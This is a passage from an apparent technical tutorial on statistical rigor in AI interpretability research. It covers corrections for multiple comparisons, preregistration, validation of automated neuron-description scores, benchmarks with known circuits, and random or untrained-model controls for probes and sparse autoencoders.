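The formula assumes independent random draws from the population that the claim covers. Ten top-activating Quora questions aren't a random draw, so they put no bound on how often the description "song titles" fails for neuron 221 on Wikipedia, or even on the rest of Quora. The formula also assumes correct labels. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among crowd workers, even on clear concepts such as "lizard", so they collected several ratings per image and combined them.

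### Testing thousands of neurons at once

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. If a researcher screens 10,000 neurons for a link with sentiment and none has one, about $10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500$ will still pass at $p < 0.05$. A paper that showed only the best five could look convincing.

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a difference between viewing photographs and rest. Without correcting for the number of tests, they found 16 voxels that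 passed at $p < 0.001$, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would give about eight in that many independent tests, and false positives tend to cluster because neighboring voxels share noise. After correction, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds.

Bennett and colleagues later published a journal article under the same title, in which they found that 26% of the 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after the experiment.

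The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 neurons, the threshold becomes $0.05/10{,}000 = 0.000005$. This keeps the probability of any false positives in the whole screen at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. With such a strict threshold, however, the researcher will miss many real but weaker effects.

In an early search, a few false leads may be acceptable as long as most leads are real. Researchers can then control the false discovery rate, as Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) do in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*:

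$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false discoveries}}{\text{all reported discoveries}}\right]$$

The standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, takes a target false discovery rate $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, and reports the first $k$ results. Suppose $q = 0.1$ and 200 of the 10,000 neurons have p-values of 0.002 or less. Chance would account for about 20 of them, or 10%, so the method reports all 200. For independent tests and many kinds of positive dependence, the method keeps the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated studies at or below $q$, but any one list can contain a higher proportion.

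*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a related method to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. Each of the 512 most active latents got a "knockoff", a synthetic copy with similar correlations but no link to the sentiment labels. A latent passed only if it predicted sentiment better than its knockoff by a wide enough margin. With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, 129 latents passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry noise or spurious correlations, but failing a strict test doesn't show that a latent has no link to sentiment. The guarantee on the false discovery rate also assumes that the knockoffs match the real distribution, but they came from a Gaussian approximation, which is a doubtful fit for values that are mostly zero.

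Effects that pass a correction for the number of tests can still be overestimated. A researcher who picks the neuron with the highest correlation is partly selecting for noise that happened to raise the score. With 100 sentences and 10,000 unrelated, independent neurons, the highest correlation will typically be nearly 0.4, and that neuron's correlation will fall to around zero on new sentences. Burns and colleagues call this the winner's curse. Researchers can avoid it by splitting the data before looking at it, choosing the neuron on one part, and reporting its score on the other. If the sentences come from templates, all sentences from the same template should go into the same part, since otherwise the second part will contain near copies of sentences in the first.

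### Choices made after seeing the data

Suppose a researcher tries every combination of 12 layers, three metrics and five prompt templates. That makes 180 analyses, and if there is no effect, about nine will pass at $p < 0.05$. If the paper reports only one analysis, readers can't correct for the rest. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice may look reasonable given the results so far.

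*Explanation Multiplicity* measured how much such choices matter for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and converted each resulting circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, reduced this only to 59.4%. Among circuits of equal size, compared only by which layers dominate, the figure was still 27%. The study covers one model and one task, and it weights all combinations equally, although researchers favor some settings over others.

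Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, found similar freedom in behavioral experiments on language models. She tested for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so expense doesn't limit this kind of search as it does in studies of people.

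The usual advice is to separate exploration from confirmation. While exploring, researchers can try anything, but what they find counts only as a hypothesis. They then preregister the confirmatory test, which means publicly committing to the hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting the data. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the rules for excluding data, and the number of prompts and models tried in pilot runs. For an interpretability study, they would also state the layer, the components to test and the method of intervention.

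While exploring the data for *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a simple rule that reached an accuracy of 0.905 on a test of neuron descriptions without reading the descriptions. Chen then froze the rule and preregistered a test on 500 features not used in the search, where the accuracy was 0.902. The paper marks every analysis chosen after seeing the data. It also lists the unexpected results, including a preregistered analysis that failed to show that the test's flaw changes how features rank.

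Reporting failures matters as much as planning the analysis. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of a geometric property of sparse autoencoder features, found the opposite of what it predicted. Its plan had already set the smallest effect that would count and how the confidence interval would be used to judge each prediction, so readers have little reason to suspect that the analysis was adjusted to get a particular result. *Explanation Multiplicity* discloses that one of its seven circuit-finding methods never ran, and that 52.3% of the remaining combinations produced no circuit. Without those figures, readers could not tell that about half of the circuits behind the main result came from a single metric.

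Preregistration is weaker for AI models than for clinical trials. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that preregistration's protection depends on the data not existing yet, whereas anyone can run a released model before filing a plan. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. Preregistration also doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a poor metric.

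### What a single case can show

Small case studies can still be useful. In *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, Trott describes many experiments as existence proofs, which show that something can happen under at least some conditions. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but it is little evidence of how common black swans are. Neuron 221 likewise refutes the assumption that a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences always reveals what the neuron encodes, however Bolukbasi and colleagues came across it. They needed the random sample of 25 to claim that the problem was widespread in BERT.

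A case study can also establish that something is possible. Work on the indirect object identification circuit traced one behavior of a small language model to particular attention heads, but it didn't show that most behaviors can be traced this way. A single case can also suggest a hypothesis to test on new examples. But Trott warns that researchers with enough freedom in designing an experiment can usually find a setting where the results fit the theory they favor. A confirming case is stronger evidence when a serious rival theory predicted a different result.

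## Checking that a score measures what it is said to measure

An automated interpretability score of 0.9 is strong evidence that a description is right only if the metric passes checks in cases where researchers already know the answer. The score should rise when the description improves, fall when somebody damages it, and be highest for the description known to be true. Several popular scores fail at least one of these checks, mostly because neurons and latents are active so rarely.

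### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described each neuron from its top-activating passages and then, given only the description, predicted the neuron's activation at every token of some new passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a$ and the predicted activations $\hat{a}$:

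$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The sums run over every token in every passage. Correlation ignores scale, so GPT-4 only has to get the relative sizes of the activations right. OpenAI, which did the work, reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly.

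A neuron may not activate in any of a handful of random passages, which would leave nothing to predict. The usual remedy is "top-and-random" sampling, which mixes five of the passages that activate the neuron most with five random ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that this reduces the score's variance but biases it toward strong activations.

Bills and colleagues checked their correlation metric in several ways. In ablation scoring, they replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this test, which takes more compute, and that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions. They also built "neuron puzzles", which *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes as artificial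 activation patterns made by hand to fit a known description.

Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed cheaper scores that treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model reads the description and some short passages, and judges which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. To compare descriptions, Paulo and colleagues tested each latent on 100 passages where it was active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it was not. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

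These scores can differ sharply for the same description. A description of one latent as active on web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognize a marked web address but couldn't predict which part of the address would activate the latent. Another description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was little help in predicting which passages would activate the latent.

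Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the raters judged how well a description fit a given text, and none of their four options let them mark a description down for also fitting texts where the latent was inactive. Agreement with these ratings therefore can't show that a score detects descriptions that are too broad.

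### Precision, recall and rare activations

A description can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it covers every activation but also many uses of "stop" that leave the latent inactive. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses the cases with "won't".

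Suppose that a latent is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and that its description matches 500 tokens, 90 of them active:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description matches | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Description does not match | 10 | 9,490 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of active tokens that the description matches, $90/100 = 90\%$. Precision is the share of matching tokens that are active, $90/500 = 18\%$, so anyone who used the description to predict when the latent is active would be wrong on 82% of the tokens it matches.

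Now suppose a researcher tests the description on all 100 active tokens and a random 100 of the inactive ones. The description still matches 90 active tokens. It matches $410/9{,}900 = 4.1\%$ of all inactive tokens, so about four of the 100 sampled will match. The apparent precision is $90/(90 + 4.1)$, or about 96%. It is higher only because the test contains 99 times fewer inactive tokens, and therefore far fewer false matches.

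| Measure | All 10,000 tokens | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 18% | 96% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Correlation | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 92.9% |

Accuracy over all tokens doesn't help either, because a description that matched no tokens would score 99%, higher than the 95.8% here.

If the researcher knows how often the latent is active, the real precision can be recovered from the balanced test. With $\pi$ for the share of tokens on which the latent is active, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the share of inactive tokens that match,

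$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

With $\pi = 0.01$, this gives 18% again. But the estimate of $F$ is based on only about four false matches. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 100 runs from about 1% to 10%, so the precision could be anywhere from 8% to 45%. A reliable estimate requires many more inactive tokens.

It also helps to choose harder inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data, so random inactive passages will rarely contain the word that matters. In the earlier example, few random passages contain "stop", so the broad description and the correct one get nearly the same score. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing inactive passages from the contexts that activate similar latents.

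### Confident descriptions that fail

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested how much a high simulation score guarantees. They sampled 300 high-scoring descriptions from the work by Bills and colleagues and took each as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

They tested whether descriptions were too broad by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each one, putting these into sentences, and checking whether the neuron was active. They tested whether descriptions were too narrow by searching a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit. On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. F1 was zero when they paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions carried some information.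 But a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday", and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Their explanation for the high scores is that the test samples rarely include text that would expose a wrong description. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the description "2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the description has a precision of 50%. Simulation scoring would reveal the error only if "2001" turned up in the sample. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. The neuron's top passages will contain "2000", so the description will nearly always look perfect.

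The figures depend on two choices. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a neuron that responded strongly to years and faintly to many other words would have low recall, even if its strong activations fit the description. They also measured precision on a list of generated phrases, which doesn't reflect how often those phrases occur in ordinary text. Neither choice explains why a neuron for days of the week would not activate on "Thursday". Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, but all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes any relationship hard to detect.

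### Damaging the description on purpose

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned these failures into a general test for metrics. They took neurons whose best-fitting concept they could identify from labeled data, and damaged the labels in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added positive labels to random inputs until there were twice as many positive labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. They recorded the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

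A separate check used neurons with a known role, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. It scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
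|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
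| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 metrics, and only the first five in the table passed. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and in simulations of ideal ones. Correlation passed when they sampled inputs uniformly but failed with top-and-random sampling, so the choice of sampling method can make an otherwise sound metric fail.

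Rare activation causes most of the failures. If a perfect description of a latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens is changed to match twice as many tokens, its precision drops from 100% to 50%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive tokens, drops only from 100% to 99.95%, because the extra matches are only 0.1% of the inactive tokens. Detection and fuzzing scores are usually accuracies on balanced sets, so they have the same weakness. For neurons that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test.

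Passing is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but its value also depends heavily on the neuron's average activation. The extra labels test adds labels at random, whereas a description that is too broad usually covers related things. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the test with broader concepts that contained the correct one, such as "animal" for "dog", and got nearly identical results.

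A cruder test replaces the whole description. When Paulo and colleagues used random descriptions, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.51, about chance. The scorer was therefore using the description, but a score can pass this test and still fail to distinguish "2000" from "2000 and 2001".

A score should stay the same after a change that doesn't affect what it is meant to measure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) paraphrased descriptions and measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. In the two models they tested, the share was between 82% and 93% for simulation and detection, but only 24% and 27% for fuzzing, so fuzzing scores depended largely on the wording.

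The way a test is built can also give away the answers. Chen's rule could do well without using any descriptions because of how the public website Neuronpedia marked the passages in its fuzzing tests. For GPT-2 small, inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and active ones had 1.9. When Chen gave a version of the rule the number of marks in the inactive passages, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

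This makes 0.838 on those passages weak evidence for a description, since anyone could beat it by counting. It doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and scores from a Llama model stayed at the same level when Chen removed the difference in marks. Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description, and checking that a shuffled description does no better than that rule. On passages cut at random points, which removes the positional clues, simulation by a commercial model called Jev gave a mean correlation of 0.331 using the right descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones.

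### Networks with known circuits

Methods for finding circuits also need to be tested on models whose mechanisms are known. One way to get such a model is to write an algorithm and compile it into a transformer. Tracr does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that the compiled transformers are unlike trained networks, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no features in superposition.

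Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits and more realistic weights, so they trained new transformers to match the internal computation of the compiled ones. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the new network. For each training update, they took two inputs and ran the algorithm on the first, but replaced the result of one step with its result from the second. They made the same replacement in the matching component of the network. The training loss penalized any difference between the algorithm's output and the network's.

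With this method, called interchange intervention training, the components assigned to the algorithm can pass every test while unassigned ones also affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever replacing an unassigned component's activation changed the output. They trained each of their main models until interventions on assigned and unassigned components both gave the right output every time on held-out data. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 85 models based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit.

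They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network by gradient descent ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons, which used circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC did not differ significantly from a gradient-based method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues took this to mean that these two methods are equally good, but a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a real difference.

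The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the models. They found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and suggested that these gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly. The known circuit also has limits, because components outside it affected the output under zero ablation, though not under mean ablation.

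### Sparse autoencoders and known features

The corresponding test for SAEs uses artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data. They counted a known direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

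In one setting, every feature was active with probability 0.625%. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers see in practice.

| SAE architecture | Equal frequencies: features recovered | Unequal frequencies: features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
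| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three failing architectures had an explained variance of about 0.67. With unequal frequencies, all four architectures reached about 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. A researcher who saw only these reconstruction scores would have had no reason to prefer TopK when frequencies were unequal.

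In the unequal setting, the SAEs mostly recovered the most frequent features. Under that distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data without learning the rest. Frequency can't explain the failures in the equal setting, where all features were equally common. There, the three architectures found other directions that rebuilt the activations fairly well.

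Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which allows exactly 20 active latents for every input, whereas BatchTopK enforces the limit only on average over a batch. TopK's advantage disappeared on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where versions with partly random components came close to matching the fully trained one. They concluded that TopK's better recovery was an artifact of the simplified data, and they do not recommend TopK on the basis of it.

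### What benchmark rankings can show

Benchmarks built on ordinary language models avoid artificial data, but they have no known set of correct features to compare results against. SAEBench compares SAEs on measures that include reconstruction, automated interpretability, how well a few latents predict a concept, and how well editing the latents changes one fact without disturbing others. A high rank means that an SAE did well on these tasks compared with other SAEs, but it can't show that the latents are the model's own features.

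The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods for finding circuits and methods for locating a chosen variable, such as the position of the correct answer, inside a model. For ordinary language models, it judges circuits mainly by how well they reproduce the full model's behavior. The top method's circuits are therefore the most faithful by this test, but circuits that use a different mechanism might have scored just as well.

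Artificial models may not resemble normally trained ones. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that InterpBench models do. The weights of an InterpBench model were distributed much like those of a normally trained model, and when they removed the components that ACDC rejected, InterpBench models behaved more like normally trained models than compiled models did. But each InterpBench model is tiny and performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on these models because they have too few features for the results to mean much.

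They argue that the benchmark still works as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny model won't find one in a large one. This is plausible when the artificial model is easier in every relevant way, but the small gradients can make it harder for some methods. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about SAEs. Their artificial features were independent, and they expect the correlations in real networks to make recovery harder. They also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true and learned features, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others at the same target sparsity.

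Success on artificial data is a poor guide to success on a real model, as the TopK result shows. But a failure on artificial data can show that a metric is unreliable. Researchers had treated high explained variance as a sign that an SAE had found the true features. One clear case of high explained variance with almost no recovery of those features refutes that inference as a general rule, even if the data is artificial. How often this happens in trained language models is still unknown.

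## Comparing results with random and untrained controls

Artificial data can expose an unreliable metric, but researchers also have to judge scores on trained language models, whose true features are unknown. One way to do this is to repeat the analysis on a system that lacks the structure they claim to have found. Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether a film review is positive, with 82% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. If the same probe reaches 80% on an untrained copy of the model, training accounts for very little of the 82%.

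The untrained copy is a null model. Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for the failure in which a researcher runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation.

### Choosing a null model

A null model should lack the structure that the claim is about and keep everything else, so the right choice depends on the claim. The natural control for "the model learned to represent sentiment" is the same architecture with random weights. To test "the model's layers add something to its token embeddings" (the tokens' initial vectors), the researcher keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes only the layers above them. To test "this direction makes the model refuse", the researcher leaves the network unchanged and replaces the chosen direction with random ones.

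| Control | How to build it | What a clear win over it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels among the examples at random and repeat the whole analysis | The score is luck, including luck from trying many layers | The probe may rely on the identity of words |
| Random weights | Reinitialize the network and feed it the same inputs | The inputs and the architecture produce the score by themselves | The trained weights may matter only through their size |
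| Weights re-drawn with matched statistics | Sample each weight matrix afresh with the trained matrix's mean and variance | The overall size of the trained weights explains the score | Any kind of training might produce it |
| Random directions | Replace the chosen direction with random ones of the same length | Any push of that size has the same effect | Other learned directions may work as well |
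| Random latents | Replace the chosen latents with others from the same SAE | Any latent has the same effect | Other carefully chosen latents may work as well |
| Noise inputs | Replace each token's embedding with fresh random numbers | The method gives high scores to anything | The words alone may produce the score |

A random control intervention should be as strong as the real one. *DV-Lens* (2026) tests whether editing selected columns of a model's weight matrices makes its text express a chosen concept. For comparison, it edits the same number of other columns in a random direction, scaled to the same size, and excludes any pair of real and random edits whose sizes differ by more than 2.5%. The real edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. Without this matching, the gap could have been due to the real edits being larger.

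*DV-Lens* made one random draw for each edit, so its figures don't show how much the control varies. The variation can be large. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled randomly chosen attention heads in the language model Pythia 1B as a control. The first reported draw raised the outcome measure from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more draws averaged 8.02%, with a maximum of 28.30%, so the first draw was extreme. In another model, OLMo 1B, the draws differed by at most about one percentage point.

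Researchers can also register a prediction for the control before running it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which studies whether language models plan rhymes ahead, registered the prediction that a model with random weights would show no jump in the probability of the target word. This held for three networks with random weights and three with shuffled weights. Another registered criterion limited how many times larger the probability could become. That turned out to make no sense for common words, so the paper switched to an absolute limit and disclosed the change.

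### Saliency maps from randomized networks

Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of control widely known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed saliency maps for the same image on a trained network and on versions with randomized weights. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. In a second test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from the original network.

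Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a method known for crisp outlines of objects, produced nearly the same map after they randomized the network's upper layers, whereas plain gradients changed. *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* (2022) summarizes the result as a failure of most methods of the time, which is harsher than what they found. Some maps barely change partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so the outline of a bird appears in the map whatever the network does.

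Later work criticized these tests. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that the choice of image task confounds the results, so some failures reflect the task and not the method. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomizing from the output layer down leaves the lower layers intact at first. Strongly active channels stay strongly active, so even a perfect method should give a partly similar map. They also showed that maps of uninformative noise pass the tests easily, because noise changes completely from one network to the next. The tests can therefore rule out a map that doesn't depend on the weights, but passing them doesn't show that a map explains the network well.

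### Control tasks for probes

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task without relying much on the representation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" without using anything the model computed about the word's role in the sentence.

Shuffled labels don't reveal this problem. If every occurrence of "walk" gets its own random label, a probe can memorize the training examples but will score at chance on new ones, however large it is. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore assigned one random label to each word in the vocabulary. "Walk" might be an adverb everywhere, in training and test sentences alike. A probe that memorizes words does well on this control task even though the labels mean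 nothing. They defined selectivity as the difference

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a linear probe reaches 95% accuracy on real parts of speech and 70% on the control task, while a larger nonlinear probe reaches 96% and 91%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity (the difference between its two scores) is 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the representation. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy. Nonlinear probes were more accurate at predicting grammatical links between words. Redesigning the nonlinear probes could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to regularize them, often didn't improve selectivity.

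In a reply titled *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. They pointed out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best model for the control task simply memorizes each word's label and predicts the most common label for words it hasn't seen. The two tasks therefore require different abilities, so subtracting one accuracy from the other doesn't cleanly remove the probe's own contribution. They preferred to keep the real task and degrade the representation, for example by removing the context around each word.

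Experiments also provide evidence against the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, which would make control accuracy the same for any representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially, for all three probing methods tested, when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one. A trained representation apparently makes it easier for a probe to identify words, which raises control accuracy and lowers selectivity. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That interpretation is safest when comparing two probes on the same representation, because a difference in selectivity across layers or models could come from how easily a probe can identify the words.

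*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This measure accounts for both the final accuracy and how hard the task is to learn. Voita and Titov found that, unlike selectivity, it doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

### Sparse autoencoders on randomized transformers

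SAEs raised the same problem on a larger scale, because their automated interpretability scores had become standard evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, published at ICLR 2026, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether those scores would drop if the transformer had never been trained.

The study used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. It compared five variants of each model, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

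| Variant | Weights | Token embeddings | Interpretability score | Variety of tokens that activate a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High | Grows in later layers |
| Re-randomized, keeping embeddings | Re-drawn with matched mean and variance | Learned | Similar to trained | Low |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Re-drawn with matched mean and variance | Re-drawn in the same way | Similar to trained | Low |
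| Step 0 | Original weights before training | Original weights before training | Similar to trained | Low |
| Noise control | Learned | Fresh noise at every token | Low | High |

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on each variant, with 32 active latents and 100 million tokens of ordinary text. They sampled 100 latents per SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. A score of 0.5 is chance.

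The trained and randomized networks had scores much closer to each other than to the noise control's. Their detection scores were also similar, and their explained variance was broadly similar and often far higher than the noise control's. In several respects, the re-randomized networks resembled the trained one more than the step-0 network did, especially in the total strength of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomizing kept the scale of the trained weights. A researcher who used only the step-0 network as a control could have mistaken a difference in scale for something learned.

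Interpretability scores rose with model size in every variant except the noise control. Since they rose for the randomized models too, the increase doesn't show that larger models have learned clearer concepts. The SAEs also grew with the models, and Heap and colleagues speculate that each latent in a larger SAE covers less and so is easier to describe. The basic result held with ten times as much training data and over a range of SAE sizes. In one check on Pythia-1B, a tiny SAE with four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one but had similar interpretability scores.

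The latents themselves did differ. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages that most activated a latent and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

with the logarithm in base 2 here, so that the unit is bits. A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomized models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one token or a few.

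In a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent in layer 20 was described as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Its top three passages were about Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the comic-book hero Tony Stark, and the only active token in all of them was "Stark". By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained model, whose description was about economic development and business, was active on "Development" in "Economic Development" and also on "Authority" in the name of a development agency.

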